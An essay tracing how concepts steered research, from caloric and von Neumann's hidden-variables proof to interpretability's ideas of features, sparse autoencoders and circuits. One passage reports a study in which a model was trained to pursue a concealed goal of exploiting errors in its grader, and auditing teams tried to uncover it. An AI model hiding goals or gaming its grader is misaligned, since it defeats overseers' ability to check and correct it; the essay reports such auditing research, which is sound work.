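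Interpretability researchers face a similar problem when they add a feature's direction to a model's activations and the output changes as they predicted. This shows that the direction influences the output, but the same change could occur even if the model isn't made of features, just as the speed of sound doesn't require a fluid.

Caloric was a misleading concept but a poor example of lock-in by the four tests for a historical case. The early choice was not very accidental, since the fluid theory gave numerical answers that the vibration theory could not yet provide. Reinforcement is plausible, because physicists had built their measurements and vocabulary around the fluid, but the example of Thomson is only suggestive. Physicists switched fairly quickly once Joule had measured, in the 1840s, how much work is equivalent to a given amount of heat, and Clausius published his revision in 1850.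 Judging by Carnot's notes, a better option may have been within reach earlier, so the fluid theory may have delayed physicists by about twenty years.

### Von Neumann's proof

Quantum mechanics predicts the probability of each result of a measurement, but usually not which result will occur. The older physics of gases used probabilities because every molecule has a definite position and speed, but nobody knows them all. Hidden variables would explain the probabilities in quantum mechanics in the same way, as unknown facts about a particle that determine each result. In 1932 the mathematician John von Neumann published a proof that many readers took to show that no such variables can exist.

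In his proof, von Neumann assumed that if physicists measure one quantity on many particles, and a second quantity on many others prepared in the same way, the two averages add up to the average of the quantities' sum. He assumed this holds even when the two quantities can't be measured together.

An electron's spin is a good example because a magnet can measure it along only one direction at a time. In suitable units, measuring the spin along a horizontal or a vertical direction always gives +1 or −1. Quantum mechanics also has an observable that is the sum of the horizontal and vertical spins. A physicist measures it by turning the magnet to a third angle, and the result is always +√2 or −√2.

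The averages do add up. If electrons are in a state where the sum always comes out as +1.414, the horizontal spin is +1 in 85.4% of measurements and −1 in the rest, which gives an average of 0.707. The vertical spin has the same average, and 0.707 + 0.707 = 1.414.

If hidden variables determine every result, then in a group of electrons whose hidden variables are identical, each quantity has the same value throughout the group, and its average is that value. If averages must add up in this group too, the values themselves must add up. But two numbers that are each +1 or −1 can add up only to −2, 0 or 2, never to 1.414 or −1.414. So if the premise about averages applies to such a group, the group cannot exist, and neither can the hidden variables.

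### Hermann's objection and Bell's

Grete Hermann, a German philosopher with a doctorate in mathematics, noticed this condition almost at once. In a 1935 essay, she wrote that the proof "stands or falls with this assumption". Quantum mechanics guarantees that averages add up in any group of particles that share a wave function, the theory's mathematical description of their state. But nobody had shown that they also add up in a smaller group selected by some undiscovered property. Hermann called the proof circular because assuming that they do means assuming that no such property affects the results, which is what von Neumann set out to prove.

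Her objection had almost no effect. Perkowitz (2025), in *Grete Hermann*, notes that the essay appeared in an obscure philosophical journal and that physicists generally learned of it only in 1974, from a book by the historian Max Jammer. Hermann was also an anti-Nazi socialist who moved from Germany to Denmark, France and then Britain during these years. Seevinck (2016), in *Challenging the gospel*, writes that the proof soon gained "cult" status.

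*Von Neumann's Impossibility Proof* (Dieks, 2018) gives a less dramatic account. Niels Bohr and Werner Heisenberg, the leading figures of what was later called the Copenhagen interpretation, read an earlier version of Hermann's essay in 1933 and took it seriously. Their colleague Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker replied that the mathematics alone does not rule out hidden variables, though he thought there were strong physical reasons against them. Hermann came to agree that looking for them was futile. In 1935 she also published a four-page summary in a well-known science journal, but it did not mention von Neumann, so physicists who read only the summary had no reason to think she had found a fault in his famous proof.

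John Bell made the same objection three decades later without knowing of hers. *On the Problem of Hidden Variables in Quantum Mechanics* (Bell, 1966) constructs a simple model in which the premise fails but every prediction is still correct. Applied to the example, the model gives each electron a hidden number, equally likely to fall anywhere between −0.5 and 0.5. The horizontal and vertical spins are both +1 if the number is above −0.354 and −1 otherwise, while the value assigned to their sum is always +1.414. An electron with the hidden number 0.1 then has the values +1, +1 and 1.414, which don't add up. But 85.4% of the numbers lie above −0.354, so the averages are exactly those of quantum mechanics.

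Bell used this example to show that only the averages over all the hidden numbers have to add up, because only these can be compared with experiments. There is no reason to expect the individual values to add up when measuring each one requires a different magnet position. He did not offer the example as a theory of how electrons work.

### Bohm's working theory

By then a serious theory with hidden variables existed. Louis de Broglie had presented the main idea in 1927, calling it a pilot wave, and gave it up after criticism from Wolfgang Pauli. Bohm rediscovered it and published a fuller version in 1952. In his theory a particle always has a definite position, and the wave function guides its motion. One equation determines how the wave function changes, and a second determines the particle's velocity from it. If the particles start out distributed as quantum mechanics requires, the equations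 keep them that way, so the theory gives the same predictions as ordinary quantum mechanics.

Bohm avoided von Neumann's conclusion by treating most measurements as producing a value instead of revealing an existing one. For example, in Bohm's theory a particle in a closed box can be at rest. When a physicist measures its momentum, the interaction sets it moving, and the result matches the standard prediction although the particle did not have that momentum before.

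Einstein found it strange that a high-energy particle could be at rest in Bohm's theory. Heisenberg complained that Bohm accepted the usual meaning of position measurements but not of momentum measurements. Pauli, quoted in *Hidden Variables* (2024), called the theory an "uncashable check" because it had no observable consequences of its own.

Another objection was that the theory is nonlocal. If two particles have interacted, the velocity of one can depend instantly on where the other is and on what a physicist does to it, even if they are far apart. Bell wondered whether every hidden-variable theory must be nonlocal, and in a separate paper he proved that any that reproduces the predictions of quantum mechanics must be. Experiments have since confirmed those predictions. According to Loewer (1998), in *Copenhagen versus Bohmian Interpretations of Quantum Theory*, Bell argued that no local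 theory of any kind can match them, so nonlocality is not a special weakness of Bohm's theory. Yet people have often cited Bell's theorem as a reason to dismiss it.

Loewer understands why physicists ignored Bohm's theory, since they mostly want to apply quantum mechanics to new problems and the theory gave them no new predictions. He is harder on philosophers of physics, who rarely mentioned it before the early 1990s and sometimes made claims that its existence refutes. Politics may also have mattered. Bohm had lost his position at Princeton after refusing to testify to Congress about communism, and he was in Brazil when his papers appeared. *Science and exile* looks for a broader explanation of Copenhagen's dominance than Bohr's personal authority. It also reports that in the early 1950s Max Born, another founder of quantum mechanics, was more concerned about Einstein's and Schrödinger's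 views than about Bohm's, which he criticised only in passing.

### What von Neumann claimed

Some philosophers think that Hermann and Bell misread the proof. Bub (2010), in *Von Neumann's 'No Hidden Variables' Proof*, points out that von Neumann knew that one cannot add up separate measurements of incompatible quantities. Von Neumann's own example was the energy of an electron in an atom, which physicists find from the light the atom gives off, without measuring the position and momentum on which it depends. For incompatible quantities, Bub argues, the rule about averages defines what their "sum" means, so it can't be false. On this reading, the proof excludes only theories in which the definite values are related to each other in the same way as the mathematical objects, called operators, that represent them in quantum mechanics, and Bohm's theory is not one of these.

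Dieks agrees, and adds that von Neumann was more careful than his reputation suggests. Von Neumann wrote that "it would be an exaggeration to claim" that causality was finished, and that quantum mechanics might turn out to be false. But in the same passage he also wrote that there was at present no reason and no excuse for talking about causality in nature, so readers understandably took away the stronger message.

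Mermin and Schack (2018), in *Homer nodded*, reply that von Neumann's assumptions provide a second way to define the sum, by adding the operators. The observable with values of ±1.414 is a sum in this sense. Under this definition, the rule about averages is a real assumption, and it can fail in groups with identical hidden variables without contradicting quantum mechanics. They think von Neumann overlooked this possibility, because he wrote that the connection between quantities and operators would have to fail instead.

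Mermin and Schack have the stronger logical argument, because the existence of a second definition is enough to make the premise open to doubt. Bub and Dieks are more convincing on what von Neumann intended. Neither side thinks the proof rules out a theory like Bohm's, so their disagreement matters less for the history of the field. The popular version of the result, that hidden variables are impossible, was wrong on either reading.

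That version's influence on research is harder to judge. In *Impossible Pilot Wave* (1982), Bell recalled learning of the proof from a book by Born, who called von Neumann's postulates very plausible. Bell could not check the proof himself at first because there was no English translation. As late as 1963, the physicists Josef Maria Jauch and Constantin Piron called the proof a rather decisive answer. Even de Broglie, whose own theory was a counterexample, admitted in 1953 that he had overrated it. These cases suggest that people relied on the proof's reputation, which can spread through citations faster than people check the argument. But Dieks also finds careful readers, such as the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who wrote in 1944 that a return to determinism was logically possible but had no evidence in its favour.

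### Could Bohm's side have won?

Cushing's *Quantum Mechanics* (1994) gave the best-known argument that the Copenhagen interpretation won by historical accident. This interpretation holds that a quantum state is a complete description and that a particle has no definite path between measurements. Cushing noted that the experiments fit a rival interpretation equally well, so they cannot explain why physicists chose Copenhagen. *QM doesn't rule OK*, a review in Times Higher Education, sums up his general thesis by comparing theories with technologies, where the winner need not be the best. His thesis is close to Arthur's model of adoption, but Cushing applied the idea to one particular decision.

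Cushing imagined a history in which de Broglie answers Pauli's criticism in 1927 and somebody proves Bell's theorem in the 1920s. Physicists might then have adopted pilot-wave theory and later found no good reason to replace it with the obscurities of the Copenhagen interpretation. Nikolić, in *Would Bohr be born if Bohm were born before Born?*, also argues that a deterministic theory would probably still dominate if it had come first.

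However, Cushing's alternative needs more than a small accident, because one physicist must win a difficult argument and another must make a major discovery about forty years early. In *Whatever happened to Bohm?*, Squires raises a different problem by asking how long it would have taken physicists to realise that they did not need to calculate the particles' paths to get the right predictions. Even if they had begun with Bohm, they might have ended up with textbooks much like today's.

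In *Complementarity and Scientific Rationality*, Saunders gives reasons why it may have been sensible to reject the pilot wave between the wars. The theory was, and still is, hard to reconcile with relativity. Its wave also travels through a space with three dimensions for every particle, so two particles require six, and hardly anyone at the time, including de Broglie, would accept such a wave as real. To explain measurements, the theory also has to apply the wave to the apparatus and eventually to the whole universe, a step de Broglie never accepted. Saunders concludes only that de Broglie's theory was not the obvious alternative, not that physicists were right to prefer Bohr.

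The early choice therefore looks partly contingent. Physicists had serious reasons to reject the pilot wave in 1927, but most did not reconsider it after Bohm answered some of the objections in 1952. The stories of Bell and de Broglie are direct evidence of reinforcement, though they are individual cases. Lock-in is also plausible because Bohm's theory made no new predictions. A physicist who switched to it would have gained very little in daily work, so even a small loss of time or reputation was enough to prevent the switch.

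The evidence is inconclusive on the last test, whether a better option was available. No experiment has favoured either Bohm's theory or the standard one, and the difficulty with relativity counts against Bohm's. But the neglect of his theory probably delayed a discovery. Knowing Bohm's theory led Bell to ask whether nonlocality is unavoidable, and his proof used only mathematics that physicists already had in the 1930s. A rival framework can therefore be worth keeping for the questions it leads researchers to ask, even if it never replaces the standard one.

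## How the word "feature" shaped the tools

Bohm's theory helped Bell by suggesting a question, but the concept of a feature has influenced interpretability more directly, because researchers built it into their tools. Once they believed that networks store features as directions, they designed a tool that describes activations only as sums of directions, and they have since treated much of its output as evidence about features. They have kept using the word "feature" as their unit of study has moved from neurons to directions, then to entries in a learned dictionary, and more recently to circles, curves and planes.

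### Five features in two dimensions

Superposition could explain why so many neurons respond to unrelated things, but in 2020 it was only a guess. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, tested whether a network would really learn to store features this way. Nobody knows the true features of a photograph or a sentence, so they used artificial data. Each input *x* is a list of numbers, one per feature. A number is 0 if the feature is absent and somewhere between 0 and 1 if it is present. The network has to squeeze this list into a shorter one, *h*, and then rebuild it:

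*h* = *Wx*

*x*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*) = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*Wx* + *b*)

*W* is a table of weights with one column per feature, and each column gives that feature's direction in the smaller space. *W*ᵀ is the same table with its rows and columns swapped, and multiplying by it measures how far *h* points along each direction. *b* is a list of adjustments called biases, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training reduces the squared difference between *x* and *x*′, counting errors on more important features more heavily.

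How a network stores five features in two dimensions depends on how often the features occur. If all five are always present, the network stores only the two most important, each in its own dimension. If each feature is absent 80% of the time, the network stores four of them, as two pairs of opposite arrows. At 90%, it stores all five, as arrows pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

Neighbouring arrows in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart. Suppose every arrow has length 1, the biases are zero, and only the first feature is present, with strength 1. The readings are then:

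| Feature | Angle from the first | Reading | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one present | 0° | 1 | 1 |
| Its two neighbours | 72° | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| The two others | 144° | −0.81 | 0 |

ReLU removes the negative readings without changing the positive ones. The two readings of 0.31 are interference, since they make two absent features look about a third as strong as the present one. A bias of −0.31 would remove them, but it would also lower the correct reading to 0.69. The network can compensate with longer arrows. If they are 20% longer and the bias is −0.45, the readings are 1 and 0 as they should be, but a feature with a strength of 0.5 reads only 0.28. In practice, the networks learned a slight negative bias.

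Interference becomes much worse when two features occur together. If two features that are not neighbours both have strength 1, each reads 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 without a bias, while the absent feature between them reads 0.31 + 0.31 = 0.62, the highest of the three. If each feature is independently present 5% of the time, such overlap is rare, because only about one in ten of the inputs with any features has two or more. If each is present half the time, the share is more than eight in ten, and superposition isn't worth the errors.

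Elhage and colleagues also measured what fraction of a dimension each feature gets. In the pentagon, five features share two dimensions, so each gets 2/5. When they trained networks with 400 features and 30 dimensions, the fractions clustered at a few values such as 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4, which correspond to opposite pairs, triangles and tetrahedra. They thought this pattern might be "too elegant to be true" of real networks.

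Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI independently reproduced the main results, so the findings are solid for this kind of network. But the experimenters had built the data from sparse, separate features that outnumbered the network's dimensions. The experiment shows that a network will store such features in superposition if its training data contains them. It doesn't show that language or images consist of such features, and Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

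The tidy shapes also depend on the set-up. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that a different training objective can produce one large block of overlapping features instead of small polygons, and that correlated data can produce clusters and cycles. Theorists still use the original model. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) uses the same equations to study when a network stores all its features and when it leaves some out, and *Spectral Superposition* (2026) gives a mathematical account of why the shapes form. Working from a simple, fully understood case is normal and useful in science, but here it means that in the best-understood example of superposition, features are directions because the model was built that way.

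### A definition left open

Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions of a feature. The loosest was any function of the input, which is too broad because it includes "cat plus car", which looks like a mixture of two features. The second was any property that people can understand, which would exclude a chemical structure that a protein-folding network had learned but chemists had not discovered. They preferred the third, a property to which a large enough network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They admitted that this definition was slightly circular. It is also hard to apply, because researchers mostly want to identify features in networks where no neuron is dedicated to them.

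They also warned against settling on a definition too early, citing the philosopher Imre Lakatos on how mathematicians improved their definitions as they worked. This was sensible advice, but it made the linear hypothesis harder to test. Elhage and colleagues noted that whether a representation is linear "depends on what you consider to be the features", so someone who finds a nonlinear code can often keep the hypothesis by choosing other features.

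Elhage and colleagues give an example of a nonlinear code that packs two numbers between 0 and 1 into one. To pack 0.37 and 0.82, it cuts the first to one decimal place and writes the digits of the second after it, which gives 0.382. No direction in a one-dimensional space can separate the two. Elhage and colleagues thought networks would rarely do this, because a network would have to unpack the numbers before computing with them. They also thought that if a network did, researchers could still treat the packed number as a linear feature and study the unpacking as a circuit.

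### From directions to a dictionary

If activations are sums of a few directions from a large set, researchers can try to recover the set. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does this in two steps. The encoder turns a layer's activations *h* into a long list of latent strengths *z*, and the decoder turns the list back into an approximation *ĥ*:

*z* = ReLU(*W*<sub>enc</sub>*h* + *b*<sub>enc</sub>)

*ĥ* = *W*<sub>dec</sub>*z* + *b*<sub>dec</sub>

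Training adjusts both tables of weights to minimise

‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + *λ*(*z*<sub>1</sub> + *z*<sub>2</sub> + …)

The squared term is the approximation error. The other term penalizes the total strength of the latents, and *λ* sets the weight of that penalty. Each latent has a fixed unit vector in the decoder.

The penalty also makes the SAE underestimate how strongly latents are active. Suppose *h* lies exactly along one latent's direction with strength 1, and *λ* is 0.2. The correct strength gives a loss of 0.2 × 1 = 0.20. A strength of 0.9 gives a lower loss of 0.19, with 0.01 from the error and 0.18 from the penalty. Later designs avoid this problem. A TopK SAE has no penalty and keeps only the *k* strongest latents, often 32 or more, while a JumpReLU SAE learns a separate threshold for each latent.

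The decoder builds in the linear hypothesis because it can only scale its vectors and add them. If a concept follows a curve, no single latent can represent it. The sparsity penalty, or the limit of *k* active latents, favours explaining each activation with few latents, however many things the network represents at once. Researchers, rather than the equations, supply the assumption that each latent is one concept. They do this when they read the texts that activate a latent, give it a name such as "Golden Gate Bridge", and treat it as the network's representation of the bridge.

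Sparsity can even work against this last assumption. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) gives the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might learn six latents, one for each colour and shape, and a blue square would activate two of them. If the two directions are perpendicular and both strengths are 1, the sparsity penalty is 2*λ*. A larger SAE can learn a "blue square" latent that points halfway between them. This latent needs a strength of only √2, which reduces the penalty to 1.41*λ* with no loss of accuracy. If an SAE has room for all nine combinations, the penalty therefore favours learning them, although the network uses only six features.

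A related problem, absorption, occurs when one concept includes another. Barez and colleagues describe a latent for words that start with S that does not activate on "short", because a latent for that word includes part of its direction. Someone using the general latent as a detector would miss the word without any warning.

These details matter because Elhage and colleagues wanted to use dictionaries to list every feature in a model. One could then check, for example, that no feature for deceptive behaviour takes part in certain circuits. This requires a complete list that does not depend on how it was produced.

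### Each design finds what it assumes

*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) identified the assumptions about how concepts are arranged that are built into each type of SAE, then tested the types on data that broke those assumptions. It scored latents with F1, which combines the share of a latent's activations that are correct with the share of the concept's instances that activate it. A perfect score is 1.

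In one test, each concept was a cluster of points on a plane. A ReLU or JumpReLU latent is active on one side of a straight line, so it can pick out a cluster on the edge of the data but not one near the centre with others around it. The best latents of both types scored 1 on a cluster that a line could separate from the rest and at most 0.5 on one that it could not.

Another test used five clusters that spread out in 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. A TopK SAE always uses the same number of latents, *k*. It accounted for 80% of the variation within a cluster only when *k* was larger than the cluster's number of dimensions, so a *k* that suited one concept was too small for more complex ones. The other types of SAE adjusted the number of latents to the concept.

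Hindupur and colleagues then designed an SAE called SpaDE, which compares activations with learned points instead of learned directions. It scored 1 on both the separable and the inseparable cluster. It also produced cleaner latents for a small language model trained on an artificial grammar and for a vision model given images of ten kinds of object.

The artificial clusters show how an SAE can fail, but not how often it does in practice. Hindupur and colleagues also tested only concepts that exclude each other, as when a picture shows either a horn or a pump. SAEs were meant for activations in which several concepts are present at once, so these tests leave out the case that matters most for superposition. SpaDE also relies on the assumption that concepts occupy separate regions, and its designers don't present it as the best choice for every purpose. Their general conclusion is still well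 supported, that an SAE finds the kind of structure it can express and changing its design changes what researchers find.

### Different sizes and different seeds

Leask and colleagues asked whether any SAE finds what they call canonical units, which would be unique, complete and impossible to break down further. They trained eight SAEs, with between 768 and 98,304 latents each, on one layer of the language model GPT-2 Small, then moved latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones. Some of the added latents improved the approximation because they carried information the smaller SAE had missed. Others made it worse because they repeated what the smaller SAE already covered, but these could replace existing latents, often several at a time.

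To find out whether latents have parts, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. A latent for Einstein broke down into parts for scientists, Germany and famous people, among others. An SAE will express almost anything as a sum of a few parts, so this breakdown doesn't show that the network itself represents Einstein by combining those parts. The stronger evidence is that the parts resembled latents that smaller SAEs had learned directly from the activations. The researchers were unsure whether canonical units exist and suggested choosing an SAE size to suit the task.

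Researchers choose an SAE's size deliberately, but the random numbers with which training begins, known as the seed, are arbitrary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the seed. They trained two SAEs with about 32,000 latents each on the same layer of a small language model, Pythia 160M, with the same data in the same order. They then used a program to pair the latents so that the pairs were as similar as possible. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its partner's (an angle of at most about 46 degrees).

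Only 42% of the latents were shared. For SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on a larger model, Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Across nine SAEs for the smaller model, about 35% of the latents in a typical one appeared in none of the other eight. Many of these unmatched latents were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, while its closest match in another SAE responded to stray characters inside longer, often foreign words.

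These figures depend on how the SAEs are designed and trained. Older ReLU SAEs agreed more, and earlier studies of GPT-2 found that SAEs shared over 90% of their latents, though those SAEs had fewer latents. Longer training increased the agreement and larger dictionaries reduced it. This last result counts against the hope that a big enough SAE would converge on the true features. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations, not a list of what the model uses.

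Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They estimated, for each latent, how likely a similar one is to appear in another run. The latents that reappear carry most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and preserve the model's predictions. The others matter little individually and mostly respond to rare surface patterns in the text. But groups of these unstable latents tend to cover the same subspace, such as a plane, across runs.

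Suppose, for example, that a network uses a whole plane to represent something. One SAE might cover the plane with arrows at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another with arrows at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Each arrow is 60 degrees from the nearest one in the other set, a cosine similarity of 0.5, so the two SAEs would have no features in common under Paulo and Belrose's test, even though both have found the same plane. In such a case the network's representation is stable and only the division into single directions is arbitrary.

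*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) concludes, much as Paulo and Belrose do, that an SAE can function well without containing features that another run would reproduce. Seeds have already misled researchers. Many used Gemma Scope, a large, free collection of ready-made SAEs from Google DeepMind, and one group used it to match features between neighbouring layers of a model. Paulo and Belrose learned from DeepMind that every SAE in the collection had started from the same seed, and they think the good matches probably depended on this.

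### Random networks and practical tasks

A dictionary can also look meaningful when the network has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on transformers with random weights and scored the latents with a common automatic test, in which one language model describes each latent and another uses the description to predict which new texts will activate it. Latents from the random transformers scored about as well as those from trained ones. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) cite this result as a warning that a method can validate structure that hardly differs from a random baseline.

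The likely explanation is that text has its own structure. Even a random network turns different words into different activations, so an SAE can find a latent for "percent" that is easy to describe. A high interpretability score is therefore poor evidence that a latent is part of what the network learned to compute, though the latents of trained networks may still be meaningful.

A practical test of SAEs is whether they help people do something better than they could without them. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported testing SAEs on detecting harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request absent from the training examples. Detectors built from SAE latents did worse than a linear probe, which is a single direction fitted to labelled examples and takes far fewer resources to make. The team then cut back its research on SAEs.

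This result counts against the dictionary more than against the idea of directions, because the probe that won was itself a direction. A probe also has an unfair advantage, since it is trained to detect a concept chosen in advance. Barez and colleagues recommend probes for detecting a known concept and SAEs for exploring what a network contains. If that is right, DeepMind's team tested SAEs on a task they are not well suited to, though many users need that task done.

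### What the dictionaries did find

SAEs have been more successful at exploration. Researchers have found latents in language models for particular monuments, Hebrew script and sycophantic phrases. In vision models they have found latents for barbers and for the shadows of dogs, which few people would have thought to build a probe for. In protein models they have found latents that match the sites where other molecules bind.

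The most impressive example is *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), in which Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a concealed goal of exploiting known errors in the system that graded its answers. Four teams who did not know the goal then investigated the model. The three that could examine its internals and training data identified the goal, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not. SAE latents helped, but so did reading the training data, so it is hard to say how much of the success was due to SAEs.

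These successes don't require latents to be canonical units, because an investigator who finds a suspicious latent can follow it up with other evidence. The failures matter more for the original hope of proving that something is absent, because a latent missing from one SAE may appear in another.

### Circles and curves

SAEs also produced some of the best evidence against the idea that every feature is a single direction. In *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (2024), Engels and colleagues clustered SAE latents and examined what each cluster represented jointly. As Leask and colleagues recount, one cluster in GPT-2 reconstructed activations for the names of weekdays that formed a cycle. The seven days lie in order around a circle, about 51 degrees apart.

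A circle suits weekday arithmetic. Moving three days forward from Saturday is a turn of 3 × 51.4 = 154 degrees, which ends at Tuesday without a special rule for passing Sunday. Engels and colleagues asked two larger models questions of this kind and changed the position on the circle inside each network. The answers shifted to match, so the models seem to use the circle rather than just contain it.

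Two directions are enough to describe the plane a circle lies in, as a defender of the linear hypothesis can point out, but neither direction means much alone. If Monday is at the far right of the circle, Tuesday and Sunday are both 0.62 of the way from the centre to the right-hand edge. The horizontal position can't distinguish them, so both coordinates are needed to identify a day.

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee et al., 2025) reports a more elaborate shape. The paper examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text, which requires tracking how many characters are on the line so far. The count lies on a curve that winds through several dimensions. Individual latents cover stretches of the curve, much as place cells in a rat's hippocampus each cover part of a room. A researcher who examined one such latent might correctly describe it as active in lines of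 medium length and never notice that it belonged to a curve.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) distinguishes two ways a dictionary can represent such a shape. A group of arrows can span the flat space that contains the curve, as two arrows span the plane of the weekday circle. Or many entries can serve as landmarks along the curve, which preserves its shape. Standard SAEs treat concepts as directions, so their designers have in effect chosen the first way without discussing it, whereas SpaDE uses landmarks.

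No one knows how common these structures are. Weekdays, months and line lengths have an obvious order, so we would expect their representations to form circles or curves, but most concepts may be simpler. Hindupur and colleagues mention evidence that refusing a request also involves several directions, which would matter more for safety than weekdays do. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* concludes that such findings show the limits of describing features as single directions, but don't establish how often the alternatives occur.

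### The definitions now in use

Researchers have responded to these findings partly by changing what "feature" means. The definitions disagree about fairly basic cases:

| Definition | Is the weekday circle a feature? | Is a random direction a feature? |
|---|---|---|
| Olah and colleagues, 2020: a function that computes one number, in practice a direction | No, because a position on it takes two numbers | Yes, if one reads the definition literally |
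| Elhage and colleagues, 2022: a property to which a large enough network dedicates a neuron | Probably not, though each day might be | No |
| Barez and colleagues, 2026: a geometric structure that predicts a concept and influences its expression | Yes | No |
| Joshi and colleagues, 2026: any subspace of a representation | The plane that contains it is | Yes |

Joshi and colleagues deliberately define a feature as "simply a subspace" and leave it to experiments to show whether a particular one means anything. This is clear and honest, but it makes it trivially true that networks have features, since any space has subspaces. Barez and colleagues set a higher standard by requiring a feature to do something. They also describe features as representations of concepts that people can interpret, yet they allow for concepts that no human has words for.

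*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* lists a formal definition of features among ten open problems for the next decade. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) propose that researchers work without one by treating the unit of study as a hypothesis in each investigation and checking it against the levels above and below. For example, someone who finds a selective neuron should test whether the rest of the population carries the same information.

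SAEs can't yet make up for the vagueness of the word "feature", because more than half of the latents can differ between two runs on the same data. If the latents were consistent, researchers who disagreed about the nature of features could at least agree on a list of them, much as geneticists could use crosses to identify genes while the gene was still loosely defined.

### Corrected or stretched

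The history of the concept includes both corrections and some stretching. In a correction, researchers give up an expectation that the evidence has contradicted. They stopped treating neurons as special, for example, and few of those who ran these tests still expect a larger SAE to converge on one true list. Leask and colleagues, who included Lee Sharkey and Neel Nanda, two of the best-known people in the field, published evidence against a belief that many of their peers held. Barez and colleagues now advise reporting how stable latents are across seeds. These examples suggest that researchers in the field can accept unwelcome results.

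The weekday circle is evidence against the 2020 claim that features correspond to directions. By widening the definition of a feature to include circles, researchers have protected the companion claim, that features are the fundamental unit, from the same evidence and let more findings count in its favour. It is now hard to say what a network without features would look like. The broader definition may well be better, but its success can't count as support for the 2020 version, which was bolder and easier to test.

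The tools have changed less than the definitions. Researchers can download trained SAEs for several popular models and browse the latents on a public website, so a single direction is still the easiest unit to start from. Researchers who think a feature may be a curve usually have to assemble it from pieces. This worked for weekdays and line lengths, where people recognised the shape once they saw it. A curved representation of something unfamiliar would appear in an SAE as latents with no obvious connection, some of which might differ from one seed to the next. Researchers could easily mistake these latents for noise. They might find out whether they have been discarding anything important by using methods that don't divide activations into directions, such as parameter decomposition.

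## How "circuit" and "reverse engineering" set the standard of success

Researchers look for circuits to explain how a network gets from a question to an answer, which even a perfect list of features would not do. They often describe this work as reverse engineering, which means taking a finished device apart to recover its design. The comparison suggests that a small set of parts produces each behaviour, and that researchers can prove they have found the right parts by running them without the rest. Finding a small subgraph and showing that it reproduces the behaviour became the usual standard for a good result. But nobody drew up a design for the network, so researchers have no original diagram to check their answer against.

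### A circuit for finishing a sentence

The standard example of a circuit in a language model comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022), which set out to explain how GPT-2 Small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The next word should be "Mary", the indirect object. One way to find it is to list the names, drop the one that appears twice and give the one that remains.

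GPT-2 Small splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector for each. It has 144 attention heads, 12 in each of 12 layers, which copy information from one token's vector to another's. Between the attention layers, layers of ordinary neurons, called MLP layers, process each vector separately. The model then scores every possible next token. Across 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates, the correct name scored 3.56 points higher than the other on average, a gap that makes it about 35 times as probable.

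Wang and colleagues worked backwards from this lead with a method they called path patching. They ran the model on the original sentence and on a version with three unrelated names. Then they reran the original, replaced one head's output with its output from the other version, and let the change reach only the part of the model they were studying. If Mary's lead shrank, the head had been carrying information that this part used.

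Only a few heads directly affected the final scores. Three of them, the name movers, attend mostly to "Mary" and copy it to the output. The researchers fed them other names to check that they copy names in general. The name was among the head's five most promoted tokens in over 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

The next round of patching showed that four earlier heads steer the name movers' attention away from "John". These four depend on still earlier heads that detect the repetition. Some of the detectors are induction heads, which researchers already knew for continuing repeated sequences in smaller models. Here they mark the position of the first "John" instead. Two other heads lower the correct answer's score, perhaps to keep the model from being overconfident. The final circuit has 26 heads in seven classes.

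The meaning of "circuit" had shifted slightly by this point. Olah and colleagues described circuits made of features, whereas Wang and colleagues described circuits made of whole attention heads, each of which may do many unrelated things when the model processes other sentences.

### Testing the circuit

To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average output over similar sentences with unrelated names, a procedure called mean ablation. The full model gave the correct name a lead of 3.56. The circuit alone came within 0.46 of that, keeping 87% of the lead. Wang and colleagues called this measure faithfulness.

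An incomplete circuit can get a perfect faithfulness score if, for example, the model has two copies of a mechanism but needs only one, and the circuit includes just one of them. Wang and colleagues therefore also tested completeness by removing the same heads from the circuit and the full model and checking whether the two still behaved alike. The two did when the researchers removed random heads or whole classes of heads. But when they searched for the most damaging combinations, they found sets of heads whose removal left the two 3.09 points apart, or 87% of the original lead, so by this test the circuit was missing something important.

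A third test, minimality, checked whether every head in the circuit contributed something, and all of them did. A simpler circuit, without the two opposing heads or the backup heads described below, came within 0.1 of the full model. It was more faithful than the larger circuit but did worse on the easier completeness tests.

The circuit also led to the prediction that, if the model finds the answer by detecting a repeated name, repeating the other name should confuse it. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. Adding another "John" instead did not increase errors. This is good evidence that the model relies on repetition, although they admit that somebody could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

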